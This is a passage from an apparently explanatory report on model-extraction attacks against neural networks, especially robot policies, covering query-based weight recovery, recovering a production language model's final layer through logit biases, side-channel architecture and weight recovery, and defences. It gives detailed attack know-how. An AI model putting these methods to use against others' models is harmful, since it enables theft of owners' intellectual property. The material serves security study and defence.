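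The bend doesn't show which side the neuron is active on. The function 2 × max(0, 1.5 − 3x) + 6x − 3 equals the one-input example everywhere, but its neuron is active on the left. With a single neuron, the flat stretch shows which side is inactive. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides, so the attacker needs a separate test to find the sign of the neuron's weights.

### Solving a whole network

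*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used these ideas to recover the parameters of networks with up to three hidden layers. The attack searches along random lines for bends, measures the slope changes, groups the measurements that belong to the same neuron and works out the signs. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

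Deeper layers are harder to recover because, on average, half of the neurons feeding them output zero at any given input. A weight attached to a zero has no effect on the answer, so the attacker gets signatures with gaps and has to merge several of them. For example, two measurements might give (6, 2, ?, 4) and (3, 1, 5, ?). Their first two entries have the same ratio, so they probably come from the same neuron. Halving the first signature and filling the gaps gives (3, 1, 5, 2).

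The table shows four of the networks that Carlini and colleagues solved. Layer sizes run from inputs to outputs.

| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The largest network, which recognises handwritten digits, took less than an hour. The attack used roughly 25 to 300 queries per parameter, compared with about one for a linear controller.

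The attack by Carlini and colleagues was limited to narrow layers because, in the general case, they had to try every combination of signs in a layer. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They applied their attack to a classifier of small colour images with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

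These methods require the raw numerical output, but many classifiers return only a label, such as "cat", and a simple policy may return only "left" or "right". An attacker can still find the boundary where one label changes to another by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off.

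*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) summarises the progress of label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues' attack needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (first version 2024) then used the bends in the boundary to reduce the time to polynomial as well. Ito, Miura and Todo have since questioned whether that attack is polynomial.

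The 2020 attack required the attacker to know the architecture, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops that requirement. Coqueret and colleagues extended the method beyond fully connected networks using electromagnetic measurements.

### A defence that lasted about a year

Kurian and Aysu proposed the first defence designed against this type of attack, TraintoDefend, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It adds a penalty during training that pushes selected pairs of neurons towards similar weights. The neurons in a pair should then switch at nearly the same inputs, so the attacker measures a mixture of both. The defence adds no computation when the robot runs the model. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

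Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different reason for the failure. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, they show that similar neurons often still switch separately, but that the attack's grouping step merged measurements from different neurons when only some of their weight ratios agreed. When they changed this step to compare all the ratios and the offset, recovery of first-layer signatures on six protected digit classifiers rose from 0% to 100%, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. The defence had made the attacker's software fail without hiding the weights, so it would have protected an owner only until somebody fixed the software.

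### The last layer of a language model

Nobody has solved a large language model completely in this way, but one of its layers is open to a much simpler calculation. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). At the end of its computation, a language model has a hidden vector h of d numbers. It multiplies h by a projection matrix W to get one score for each of the v tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary:

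z = Wh

The vocabulary usually has many more entries than the hidden vector. Suppose v = 5 and d = 2. Every answer contains five scores, but every answer is a weighted sum of the same two columns of W, so all answers lie in one plane. An attacker who collects scores for many prompts can count the independent directions in them and learn that d is 2. Two directions that span the plane also give W, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible d × d matrix G. The answers can't determine G, because Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h).

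Commercial services did not return all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to raise different tokens into the top few and so reconstructed the full list. They recovered the projection matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the size of the hidden vector and estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries.

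The attack revealed nothing about the weights of the earlier layers, which compute h and hold most of what the model has learned. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The most direct remedy the paper discusses is to stop customers from combining biases with log-probabilities.

A robot's planner would be exposed to this attack if its service returned scores. A planner that returns only the next skill, such as "pick", gives the attacker far less information. For a VLA, the attack depends on how many numbers the model outputs. If the model computes 14 joint commands from a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers, its answers span at most 14 dimensions, so the attacker can't determine the vector's width from them. A model that computed a chunk of 700 numbers from one hidden vector of 256, through a plain linear layer, would reveal that width. These conclusions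 follow from the algebra, and the 2024 experiments did not test them on a VLA.

### Numerical precision

To measure a slope, the attacker makes two nearby queries and divides the difference between the answers by the distance between the inputs. The inputs must be so close that no other neuron switches between them, which makes the difference between the answers tiny too, and rounding errors can be larger than it. Even with 64-bit numbers, the basic method of Carlini and colleagues recovered first-layer weights only to within about 10⁻⁶. The error grew to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which could stop the attack before the third. They reached the accuracy in the table by measuring each neuron's critical points again.

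Graphics processors often run neural networks with 16-bit numbers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) explains that neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. In the one-neuron example, the inputs 0.7 and 0.700001 would round to the same number, so the measured slope would be zero. The inputs 0.7 and 0.8 give answers of about 1.2 and 1.8, and rounding those answers changes the slope by at most about 0.01. This longer step works because the example has only one neuron, whereas in a network with hundreds it would probably cross several bends.

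Qaiss and colleagues conclude that query attacks don't apply to their 16-bit image classifiers, which are also larger than the networks solved so far and of a different type. They base this conclusion on reasoning, not on a failed attack.

Rounding only the answers protects a model less than computing in low precision throughout. Noman and colleagues found that rounding disrupted the original attack, but Wu and colleagues report that Noman's group still recovered models by using longer steps. The weights and internal calculations kept their full precision in those tests, so the tests don't show what happens when every layer rounds.

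Robots make this somewhat easier for the attacker because they return many numbers at once. Suppose a second output uses the same neuron as the two-input example but with an outgoing weight of −1. At the bend, the slopes of the first output change by (6, 2) and those of the second by (−3, −1). Both pairs have the ratio 3 to 1, so the attacker gets two measurements of the same signature without extra queries. Abad and colleagues combine all the outputs this way, and their method recovered parameters more accurately than a single-output attack, particularly with 32-bit numbers. They also tried to improve it with longer steps, but at low precision these could make the results worse, because the attacker could no longer tell reliably when a step had crossed a bend.

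### Smooth activations

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered ReLU the only assumption essential to their attack. Many newer networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. These lack the sharp corner that the attack looks for in ReLU, but their curvature also contains information about the weights.

For one smooth neuron with incoming weights (3, 1), the table of second derivatives is a multiple of

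| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 |

The entries are products of the weights, so they give the ratio 3 to 1 but again not the sign, because (−3, −1) would produce the same entries. A layer with many neurons produces a sum of such tables, and different outputs mix them in different proportions. With enough mixtures, the attacker can look for the set of neurons that explains all of them.

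Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tried this in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* on small image classifiers built as transformers, the architecture behind most language models and VLAs. They attacked one block with 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. With 8,193 queries, they approximately recovered the direction of each neuron's weights, with an average cosine similarity to the true directions of 0.92 for GELU activations and 0.94 for SiLU (1 is a perfect match). They then fitted the block's remaining parameters on another 12,000 queries and put the copied block back into the classifier. The modified classifier chose the same label as the original for 93% of images with GELU and 95% with SiLU.

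Smooth activations did not prevent the attack, but it produced only a partial copy, not a solution accurate to nine decimal places. Rounding and added noise reduced recovery at first, but when Hasan and Vassilev widened their steps, the average similarity returned to about 0.91 or 0.92.

Access is the greater obstacle, because the attacker has to send chosen numbers directly into a block in the middle of the network and read what comes out. Someone who sends images to a VLA can't do that, although a robot that splits its model between an on-board computer and a server might expose a block's inputs and outputs. The attack also needs 2d² + 1 queries for a block with d inputs, which is about 8.4 million queries for 2,048 inputs.

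### A walking robot as a target

Extracting a VLA with three billion weights would take too many queries. Even at 25 queries per weight, a robot making two calls a second would need more than a thousand years to answer them. The networks that keep a legged robot walking are much smaller. One might take 48 readings from joints and motion sensors, pass them through hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, and output 12 joint targets (sizes chosen for illustration). It would have about 191,000 parameters, less than a sixth of the number in the image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked. At 50 calls a second and 25 to 300 queries per parameter, the queries would take between 27 hours and 13 days.

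Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, however, and the smaller walking network may be harder to solve than the image classifier. The classifier narrows from 3,072 inputs to 256 neurons, while the walking network widens from 48 inputs to 512. Carlini and colleagues needed their exponential sign search for networks that widen, and Qaiss and colleagues describe the polynomial-time attacks as aimed at small or simple networks that narrow.

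Extraction also depends on the network's activation function. Training code for legged robots often uses ELU, which is straight for positive inputs and curved for negative ones. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) mentions existing work on extracting networks that use ELU or HardTanh, which limits values to a fixed range. It notes that the results depend on the function and on what the attacker can see.

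Researchers have tested how activation functions and precision affect extraction from ordinary networks. None of these experiments involved a robot's controller, so the points below about clipping, filtering and sensor noise are inferences from the mathematics.

Many robots clip actions to a safe range. If software limits the output of the one-neuron example to 3, the output rises from x = 0.5 to x = 1 and then stays flat. The attacker can still measure the slope of 6 between those points, but sees a second bend at x = 1 caused by the clipping and learns nothing from inputs beyond it. Clipping is the same operation as HardTanh, so an attacker could probably treat it as one more layer if enough inputs produce commands inside the limits.

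Smoothing filters are a nuisance rather than a barrier. Suppose the robot sends its motors 80% of the previous command plus 20% of the policy's new action u:

yₜ = 0.8 × yₜ₋₁ + 0.2 × uₜ

An attacker who knows or works out these percentages can reverse the filter using uₜ = (yₜ − 0.8 × yₜ₋₁)/0.2. But this can multiply errors in the logged commands by up to (1 + 0.8)/0.2 = 9, which is a serious loss of precision for an attack that depends on tiny differences.

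Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose it shifts each logged action by about 0.01 and the attacker uses steps of 0.001. The error in a single slope is then about 14, more than twice the slope of 6. Reducing the error to 0.06, or 1% of the slope, takes averaging over about 56,000 pairs of readings. At 50 readings a second, that is 37 minutes for one slope, and the network has thousands. Steps of 0.1 would need only six pairs but could again cross other bends.

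When the noise is in the sensors, averaging also blurs the bends. If the true input is 0.5 but the reading varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the average answer is 0.15 instead of 0, and the corner becomes a curve. This doesn't affect an attacker who sees the exact numbers the policy received. A log of normal walking contains those numbers, but the attacker didn't choose them. A search for critical points needs pairs of inputs that differ by a precise amount in one direction, which a real leg can't produce. The attacker would have to disconnect the policy from the sensors, feed it invented readings, and reset any memory of earlier steps before each query. Someone with that much control over the robot's computer may well be able to copy the policy's file instead.

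## Finding a model's architecture from timing, power and memory use

Most attacks on a network's weights start from a known architecture. If the owner keeps the architecture secret, an attacker may still be able to work it out from side channels, such as how long the computation takes, how much power it draws or how it uses memory, without seeing the model's answers. Researchers call a recorded series of these measurements a trace.

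### Why layers look different

A network runs its layers mostly one after another, and different types of layer load the hardware differently. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called kernels, across an image, so it reads few weights but uses each of them many times. A linear layer (also called fully connected) uses each weight once per input. Two layers of plausible size show the difference:

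| | Convolution, 64 channels in and out, 3 × 3 kernels, 56 × 56 output | Linear, 4,096 inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 36,864 | 16.8 million |
| Multiplications | 115.6 million | 16.8 million |

The convolution does about seven times as many multiplications as the linear layer, with less than 1% of the weights. It keeps the arithmetic units busy for a long time, while the linear layer mostly waits for data from memory. A pooling layer, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest or average value in each small patch, has no weights and finishes quickly.

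Layers also differ in how they use the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data and code. Software libraries split a large matrix multiplication into blocks, so the number of times the processor runs the block routine depends on the size of the matrices. A second program that shares the cache can time its own access to that routine, and if the access is fast, the program running the model has probably just used it.

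Traffic to main memory can reveal how the layers connect, because a layer reads its input from the addresses where an earlier layer wrote its output.

### Guessing the size from the response time

When a computer handles one input at a time, it may spend most of its time reading weights. Three billion weights at 2 bytes each are 6 GB, and a computer that reads 200 GB per second needs 30 ms to read them. An attacker who measures 30 ms can reverse the calculation:

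number of weights = time × memory speed ÷ bytes per weight = 0.03 × 200 billion ÷ 2 = 3 billion

This estimate can easily be wrong. If the owner has stored each weight in 8 bits (1 byte), the same model takes 15 ms, and an attacker who assumes 2 bytes per weight will estimate 1.5 billion parameters, half the true number.

Compute-bound layers, in which the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights from memory, make the estimate too high instead. For example, if the robot's images and instruction become 800 tokens, and a model with 3 billion weights does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, it performs 4.8 trillion operations. These take 96 ms on a processor that performs 50 trillion per second. From that time, the formula gives 9.6 billion weights.

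Many VLAs also run part of the network repeatedly, refining random numbers into an action chunk over several denoising steps. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how VLAs use computer hardware, reports that they typically take four to ten steps. If the part that produces actions has 300 million weights, each step reads 0.6 GB. Ten steps read 6 GB and take 30 ms, so this part looks like a network ten times its size.

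The formula's errors are large in practice. Jung and colleagues ran four VLAs with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for mobile robots that reads memory at about 200 GB per second. One call took between 304 and 2,603 ms, so the formula would give 30 to 260 billion parameters.

An attacker who can time individual stages gets a much closer estimate of the model's size. The same study profiled OpenVLA, which outputs the numbers in an action one at a time, on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. A seven-number action took 210 ms, including 141 ms for six repeated passes through the language model, or 23.5 ms per pass. At the card's memory speed of about 1,000 GB per second, the formula gives roughly 12 billion weights, which is less than twice the actual figure of about 7 billion.

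### From a trace to a list of layers

To recover individual layers, an attacker needs reference traces from known networks. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used the energy counters in an Intel Xeon W-2123 processor. The attacking program and the victim model ran in separate Docker containers, which are isolated software environments on the same machine. But the counters cover the whole machine, so the attacking program could read them 1,000 times a second.

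For the profiling stage, the researchers recorded 50,000 traces from 10,000 networks. They used a standard profiling tool to label each reading with the layer that was running at the time. They then trained a neural network to assign a layer type to each reading in a new trace. To attack a victim model, they sent it one batch of images, recorded the counters and used the trained network to divide the trace into layers.

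Dividing a trace into layers was difficult because the layers' durations varied widely. In one trace, a single convolutional layer accounted for more than half the readings, while a linear layer had only one or two. A network trained only to label readings correctly could miss the short layers and still score well. The researchers therefore added a penalty that multiplies together the average probabilities of the correct label for each layer, so missing one layer makes the whole product small.

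Seven further networks estimated the settings of each layer, such as the kernel size and the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step). The number of kernels can take too many values for simple classification, so the researchers estimated the layer's total work instead and solved for the missing number:

work = C_in × K² × C_out × H × W × B

C_in and C_out are the numbers of input and output channels, K is the kernel width, H and W are the height and width of the output, and B is the number of images in the batch. Suppose the previous layer produced 64 channels, the kernel is 3 × 3, the output is 56 × 56 and the batch has 64 images. Each output channel takes about 115.6 million multiplications. If the attacker estimates from the trace that the layer performs 8 billion multiplications, it has about 69 output channels. Designers usually choose powers of two, so the attacker rounds this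 to 64.

Each layer's output size must match the next layer's input size. A 7 × 7 image with 512 channels contains 25,088 numbers, so a linear layer directly after it must have 25,088 inputs. An attacker can reject a guess of 4,096 inputs, even if it closely matches the part of the trace for that layer.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on 1,152 architectures of up to 152 layers that they had not used for training. Its guesses at the sequence of layers scored 99.75% on a measure based on how many layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them. For the layer settings, the average F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 99.60%.

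These figures come from favourable conditions. When the researchers recorded victims on a different Intel processor, the sequence score fell to 59.83%. It recovered to 97.55% after they retrained their networks with traces of 100 architectures from the new processor. An attacker therefore needs a computer like the victim's. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) treats access to an identical device as a standard assumption of such attacks. The assumption is reasonable for a robot built around a retail computer.

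Batch size is a bigger obstacle. *DeepTheft* ran the victim model on 64 to 256 images at once, whereas a robot normally processes one observation at a time. A layer that takes 64 ms for 64 images might take about 1 ms for one image, which leaves time for only one reading. Faster layers would finish between readings.

The tested networks also consisted mainly of convolutions, while most VLAs consist largely of transformer layers. Rounding to a power of two would turn a layer with 1,152 outputs into one with 1,024. But a transformer usually repeats one block many times with the same dimensions, so an attacker might only need to work out one block and count the repeats. Nobody seems to have tested this on a VLA.

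### What each channel requires

Some channels need less access than *DeepTheft* did, and some need much more. The last column applies each one to the packing robot.

| Measurement | Access needed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Sending requests, or timing the replies | A customer of the hosted model, or anyone who can log the robot's messages |
| Shared cache | A program on the same processor | The maker of an app installed on the robot |
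| GPU counters and switching delays | A program on the same graphics processor (GPU) | The maker of an app that runs its own vision network |
| Power sensors | A program with permission to read them | The maker of a monitoring app |
| Memory-bus traffic | An open computer and a tap on the bus | A technician with the robot on a bench |
| Electromagnetic signal | A probe close to the chip | A technician, or possibly someone with an antenna nearby |

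Response time reveals the least about a model's architecture. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Duddu and colleagues that used timing alone to estimate the depth of a network running on an Intel Xeon server. The attack worked only for models the attacker already knew.

An attacker who can run a program on the same processor can learn more. Cache Telepathy (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) recovered a model's layers and many of their dimensions on a four-core Xeon, but couldn't identify the stride of convolutional layers.

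According to Gao and colleagues, an early attack on GPUs used Nvidia's profiling tools and found only the number of neurons in the input layer. A later attack, Leaky DNN, exploited the delays that occur when a GPU switches between programs. It slowed the victim down to get more measurements per layer and recovered the architecture of shallow networks.

An attacker may not need special privileges to take power readings. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes work by Arefin and Serwadda, who logged a GPU's power draw with Nvidia's ordinary monitoring tool and used the readings to tell convolutional architectures apart.

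An attacker usually has to open the computer to tap the memory bus. Hu and colleagues combined bus traffic with electromagnetic measurements on an Nvidia K40 GPU and recovered the layers' types and connections, but not their detailed settings. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022) explains that events on PCI Express, the link between a desktop's processor and its GPU, reveal how much data moves, to which addresses and for how long. A Jetson's processor and GPU share memory, so weights don't cross such a link.

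A probe near the chip gives more detail without an electrical connection. Gao and colleagues report that Maia and colleagues placed a magnetic sensor near Nvidia GPUs and scored 88.2% at recovering the sequence of layers in 64 test networks. Liang and colleagues measured a GPU from several metres away but recovered only shallow networks. *Kraken* (2026) shows, as a proof of concept, that an attacker can also detect a signal at a distance from an RTX 4090 running a language model, though the paper deals mainly with weights.

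### Matching one layer at a time

*TPUXtract* describes the most detailed recovery so far. The attack targeted Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks on devices such as cameras. The chip accepts only 8-bit models. It processes one input at a time, which is closer to a robot's normal operation than the large batches in *DeepTheft*.

Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, scanned the chip in a 10 × 10 grid and fixed an electromagnetic probe over the spot with the strongest signal. They recorded the signal while the victim model ran, then ran their own test networks on the same board and compared the traces.

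The researchers considered 5,528 possible configurations for a layer, so testing two layers together would have meant trying 5,528², or about 31 million, combinations. Instead, they tested all the candidates for the first layer and kept the one whose trace correlated best with the victim's. They then fixed that layer, tested the candidates for the next one, and repeated the process until the victim's trace ended. Fixing the earlier layers matters because they determine the size of the current layer's input. For example, the same pooling layer produces a very different trace after a convolution with 32 kernels than after one with 8.

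The attack took about three hours per layer, so a network with 63 layers would take nearly eight days and one with 242 layers about a month. Accuracy averaged 99.91% over 18 vision models, and the mistakes were minor. In MobileNet V2, for example, the attack estimated 963 nodes for a linear layer that had 965.

The figure covers the layers' settings better than the connections between them. Some networks merge a layer's output with that of a much earlier layer, and the trace shows the merge but not which earlier layer it used. For the evaluation, the researchers assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly. They also needed to run their own models on the victim's board and use one of its pins to mark the start of each computation. So a thief would have to take the robot's computer to a laboratory, or at least have an identical board and enough control over the original.

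### What a robot adds

None of these experiments targeted a working robot, and neither did any of the 27 physical side-channel studies that Horváth and colleagues classify or the 19 earlier attacks listed in *TPUXtract*. The closest hardware tested was the Jetson Nano, a smaller relative of the computers in many mobile robots. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used electromagnetic and timing measurements to distinguish networks running on it, but the attacker had to know the candidate networks in advance. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) list drones among the exposed devices because people can physically access their hardware, which is a good reason for concern but not experimental evidence.

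Work from 2026 on models that resemble parts of a robot's software mostly aims to recover something other than the architecture. *Shape and Substance* (2026) shows that an ordinary program can infer the shape of an image, and something about its content, from the execution time and cache use of a vision-language model on the same machine. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) targets a language model's prompts and output. Neither recovers an architecture, but both results matter for the packing robot's planner, whose prompt may be the owner's main secret.

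A thief may not need to recover every layer, though. If the owner fine-tuned a public VLA, it is enough to find out which one. The four models that Jung and colleagues compared differ in ways that a trace, or even a log of actions, could reveal:

| Model | Parameters | Passes to produce the actions | Actions per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | about 3 billion | 4 | 16 |
| π0.5 | about 3 billion | 10 | 10 |
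| OpenVLA-OFT | about 7 billion | 1 | 8 |
| Cosmos-Policy | about 2 billion | 5 | 16 |

Anyone who could count the passes could tell these four apart. A match would be a strong hint but not proof, because an owner can change the number of denoising steps or the chunk length. Identifying a known model this way seems more realistic on a robot than fully recovering an unknown network, and for many robots it would be just as useful.

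A robot's cameras have a fixed resolution and its policy runs in a regular cycle, so each call does nearly the same work and an attacker can average traces from many calls. At two calls a second, the attacker gets 100 traces in 50 seconds, and averaging them reduces independent noise to a tenth. A third-party app could record the traces. For example, a warehouse might install a stock-counting app on the robot's computer without considering that the app could also read a power sensor.

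Other software running on the robot interferes with the measurements. In *DeepTheft*, a web server on the victim machine lowered the sequence score from 98.13% to 94.77%, and a majority vote over three traces raised it to 96.91%. Interference from a packing robot's mapping and camera software may be harder to remove than a web server's, because some of that software runs in step with the policy, and averaging doesn't remove a disturbance that occurs at the same point in every cycle. Changes in the processor's clock speed, for instance to save battery, would also stretch or compress the trace, so references recorded at one speed may not match traces recorded at another.

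If the VLA runs in the cloud, someone at the robot can measure only the network traffic. Encryption hides the contents of messages but usually not their size or timing. A chunk of 50 actions for 14 joints takes 2,800 bytes at 4 bytes per number. Someone who knows the robot has 14 joints could work out the chunk length from the size of the reply, unless the service compresses or pads its replies. The response time includes network delay and any queue at the server, which makes estimates of the model's size even less reliable.

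### Defences and their delays

Restricting access to the counters is the defence with the least overhead, since it adds no delay to the policy. Ordinary Linux users lost access to Intel's energy counters after researchers published an earlier attack, but Gao and colleagues found that Docker containers and some Amazon cloud machines still had access. They reported the Docker problem in July 2023, and Docker's security team planned a fix. On a robot, the owner has to let the battery and cooling software read the sensors while denying access to third-party apps.

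Limiting how often power can be read also helps. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a limit of one energy reading per second would combine about three calls of the fastest VLA above into one number. But if the sensor reports instantaneous power instead of an average, an attacker could sample a different point in the cycle each time and assemble a trace over several minutes.

Process isolation works only if it covers the shared hardware. The containers in *DeepTheft* kept the programs' files and memory separate, but both programs affected the same energy counters. Running third-party apps on a separate computer closes the cache, GPU and power-counter channels, but doesn't stop an attacker who uses a probe. The extra computer also costs money, takes up space, uses battery power and adds a short delay whenever an app and the policy exchange data.

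Constant-time scheduling hides variations in the response time. If a policy takes 300 to 340 ms and the robot releases every answer at 350 ms, this adds 10 to 50 ms and hides the differences between calls, but the release time still reveals roughly how large the model could be. Holding the answer until 500 ms hides more but adds at least 160 ms, or nearly five control periods of 33 ms. The added delay makes the robot act on older images. In simulations by Jung and colleagues, acting on older images because the next call started earlier during the current movement reduced the success rate by up to 56 percentage points. A fixed release time also does not hide the power and electromagnetic signals during the computation.

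To obscure those signals, *TPUXtract* suggests inserting meaningless operations at random points, changing the order of layers where possible, or running other operations on the chip at the same time, so that the attacker's templates no longer line up with the trace. Kurian and colleagues did not measure how well these defenses work or how much overhead they add. On a policy that takes 304 ms per call, 10% extra work would add about 30 ms, or nearly one control period, and use more of the battery.

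*DeepTheft* includes a rough test of noise as a defence. A heavy memory load on the eight-thread processor reduced the sequence score from 99.75% to 46.71%. No robot could run its policy well on a computer that busy. The researchers also point out that an attacker can reduce the noise by repeating the measurement. Dummy operations at random positions are harder to average out, because the attacker first has to find and remove them.

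Random dummy work is awkward to add on some chips. The Edge TPU can't execute an if-else instruction, so a program running on it can't skip a layer conditionally. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) worked around this limit in *No TPU Left Behind*, which describes a defence for weights. They stored several versions of each layer and selected one at random by multiplying the others by zero, so model size and inference time grow in proportion to the number of versions. Dummy layers built this way would add similar overhead, since the chip would have to compute them whether or not the model used the result.

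## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic measurements

An attacker who knows a network's architecture can try to recover its weights from the same signals, but needs much finer measurements. A whole layer may keep a graphics processor busy for a millisecond, while the multiplication that uses one weight takes a few billionths of a second and barely changes the power draw. The usual method is correlation power analysis (CPA), which Brier, Clavier and Olivier described in 2004 for recovering keys from encryption chips. It works with both power readings and the electromagnetic signal near the chip.

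### Guessing one weight

A processor stores each result in a register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. Cells draw current when they change, so the chip's power use depends slightly on the number it is storing. An attacker can test guesses about that number against many recordings of the power use, called traces, but can't read it from a single trace.

Suppose a chip multiplies each input by a secret weight of 3 and draws more power when more bits of the product are 1. The attacker sends the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and records the power each time. For every possible weight, the attacker then calculates the products and counts the 1s in their binary form.

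| Input | True weight 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 11, 2 bits | 5 = 101, 2 bits | 6 = 110, 2 bits |
| 3 | 9 = 1001, 2 bits | 15 = 1111, 4 bits | 18 = 10010, 2 bits |
| 5 | 15 = 1111, 4 bits | 25 = 11001, 3 bits | 30 = 11110, 4 bits |
| 7 | 21 = 10101, 3 bits | 35 = 100011, 3 bits | 42 = 101010, 3 bits |

Without noise, the measured power follows the pattern 2, 2, 4, 3. A guess of 5 gives 2, 4, 3, 3, which has a correlation of 0 with the measurements, so the attacker rejects it. A guess of 3 gives a correlation of 1, but so does a guess of 6, and more inputs would not separate them because doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end.

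What usually separates them is the addition that follows. A neuron sums many products, and the chip keeps a running total, the partial sum:

z(i+1) = w(i)x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Suppose the partial sum was already 5 when the chip reached the secret weight. With a weight of 3, the new totals are 8, 14, 20 and 26, which have 1, 3, 2 and 3 set bits. With a weight of 6, they are 11, 23, 35 and 47, which have 3, 4, 3 and 5. The correlation between the two lists of bit counts is 0.82, so the guesses no longer look identical.

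The Hamming-weight model of leakage counts set bits, while the Hamming-distance model counts the bits that flip when the new total replaces the old one. Going from 5 (0101) to 8 (1000) flips three bits. For the four inputs, a guessed weight of 3 gives 3, 3, 2 and 5 flips, and a guess of 6 gives 3, 2, 3 and 3. The correlation between these lists is 0.13, so an attacker whose measurements follow bit flips could tell the guesses apart much more easily.

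An attacker guessing the first weight in each sum has no earlier total to use. Doubling a floating-point number changes only its exponent, the part that sets its scale. Qaiss and colleagues compared the correct first weight with the closest wrong guess that differed only in the exponent. In at least 98% of cases, the number of set bits differed by at most 1, a difference that a little noise would hide. *Kraken* recommends guessing the first two weights together.

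### From one weight to a whole network

The attacker has to recover the weights in order, because each recovered weight gives the partial sum needed to test guesses for the next. After completing a layer, the attacker moves on to the next layer, as in equation solving.

The attacker therefore needs to know the exact inputs as well as the architecture. Horváth and colleagues list three conditions that published attacks share: the attacker has an identical device to practise on, can get close to the target and faces no countermeasures. Some attacks also require details of the chip's design.

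CPA doesn't need the network's outputs, so smoothing and clipping a robot's motor commands doesn't affect it, though this would interfere with equation solving. The inputs only have to be known and varied, so in principle a log of the robot's ordinary work is enough, provided the attacker can match each trace to the right camera image or joint reading.

### Microcontrollers

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, first showed that power and electromagnetic measurements can reveal weights. They measured multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of fully connected layers) running on microcontrollers, the small, slow processors in many appliances. They used power, electromagnetic and timing measurements to recover the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. The attacker knew the inputs but did not know the architecture beforehand.

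The attack produced an approximate copy, recovering seven bits of each 32-bit weight, according to a survey by Horváth and colleagues. Qaiss and colleagues list it among attacks that recovered a small number of weights from the early layers of small models.

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of only one weight in October 2026. It was the first weight in the first layer of a network with 67 weights and layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. The attacker knew the architecture and chose the input that this weight multiplied.

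They used templates instead of plain correlation. First they loaded 500 networks with random, known weights onto the board and recorded 50,000 traces. These showed how much power the chip drew, on average, for each number of set bits in the product. To test a guess ŵ on the target network, they calculated the number of set bits cᵢ(ŵ) for each input and looked up how probable the measured trace tᵢ was under the matching template. The guess with the highest total won:

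L(ŵ) = Σ log p(tᵢ | cᵢ(ŵ))

There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −2 and 2. Fillo and colleagues first tested 40,001 evenly spaced values using only the leading bits, refined the best six, and then tested 22,550 candidates using all the bits. The true weight was 1.43. The other five finalists were close to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it, and to −1.43, as expected from the example above.

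The attack recovered the exact weight in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more. But the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers profiled and attacked the same physical board, which ran at 7.37 MHz. Their software calculated each floating-point multiplication through a long series of integer instructions, although the chip has hardware that does this directly. Each multiplication therefore left several separate marks in the trace.

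### Graphics processors
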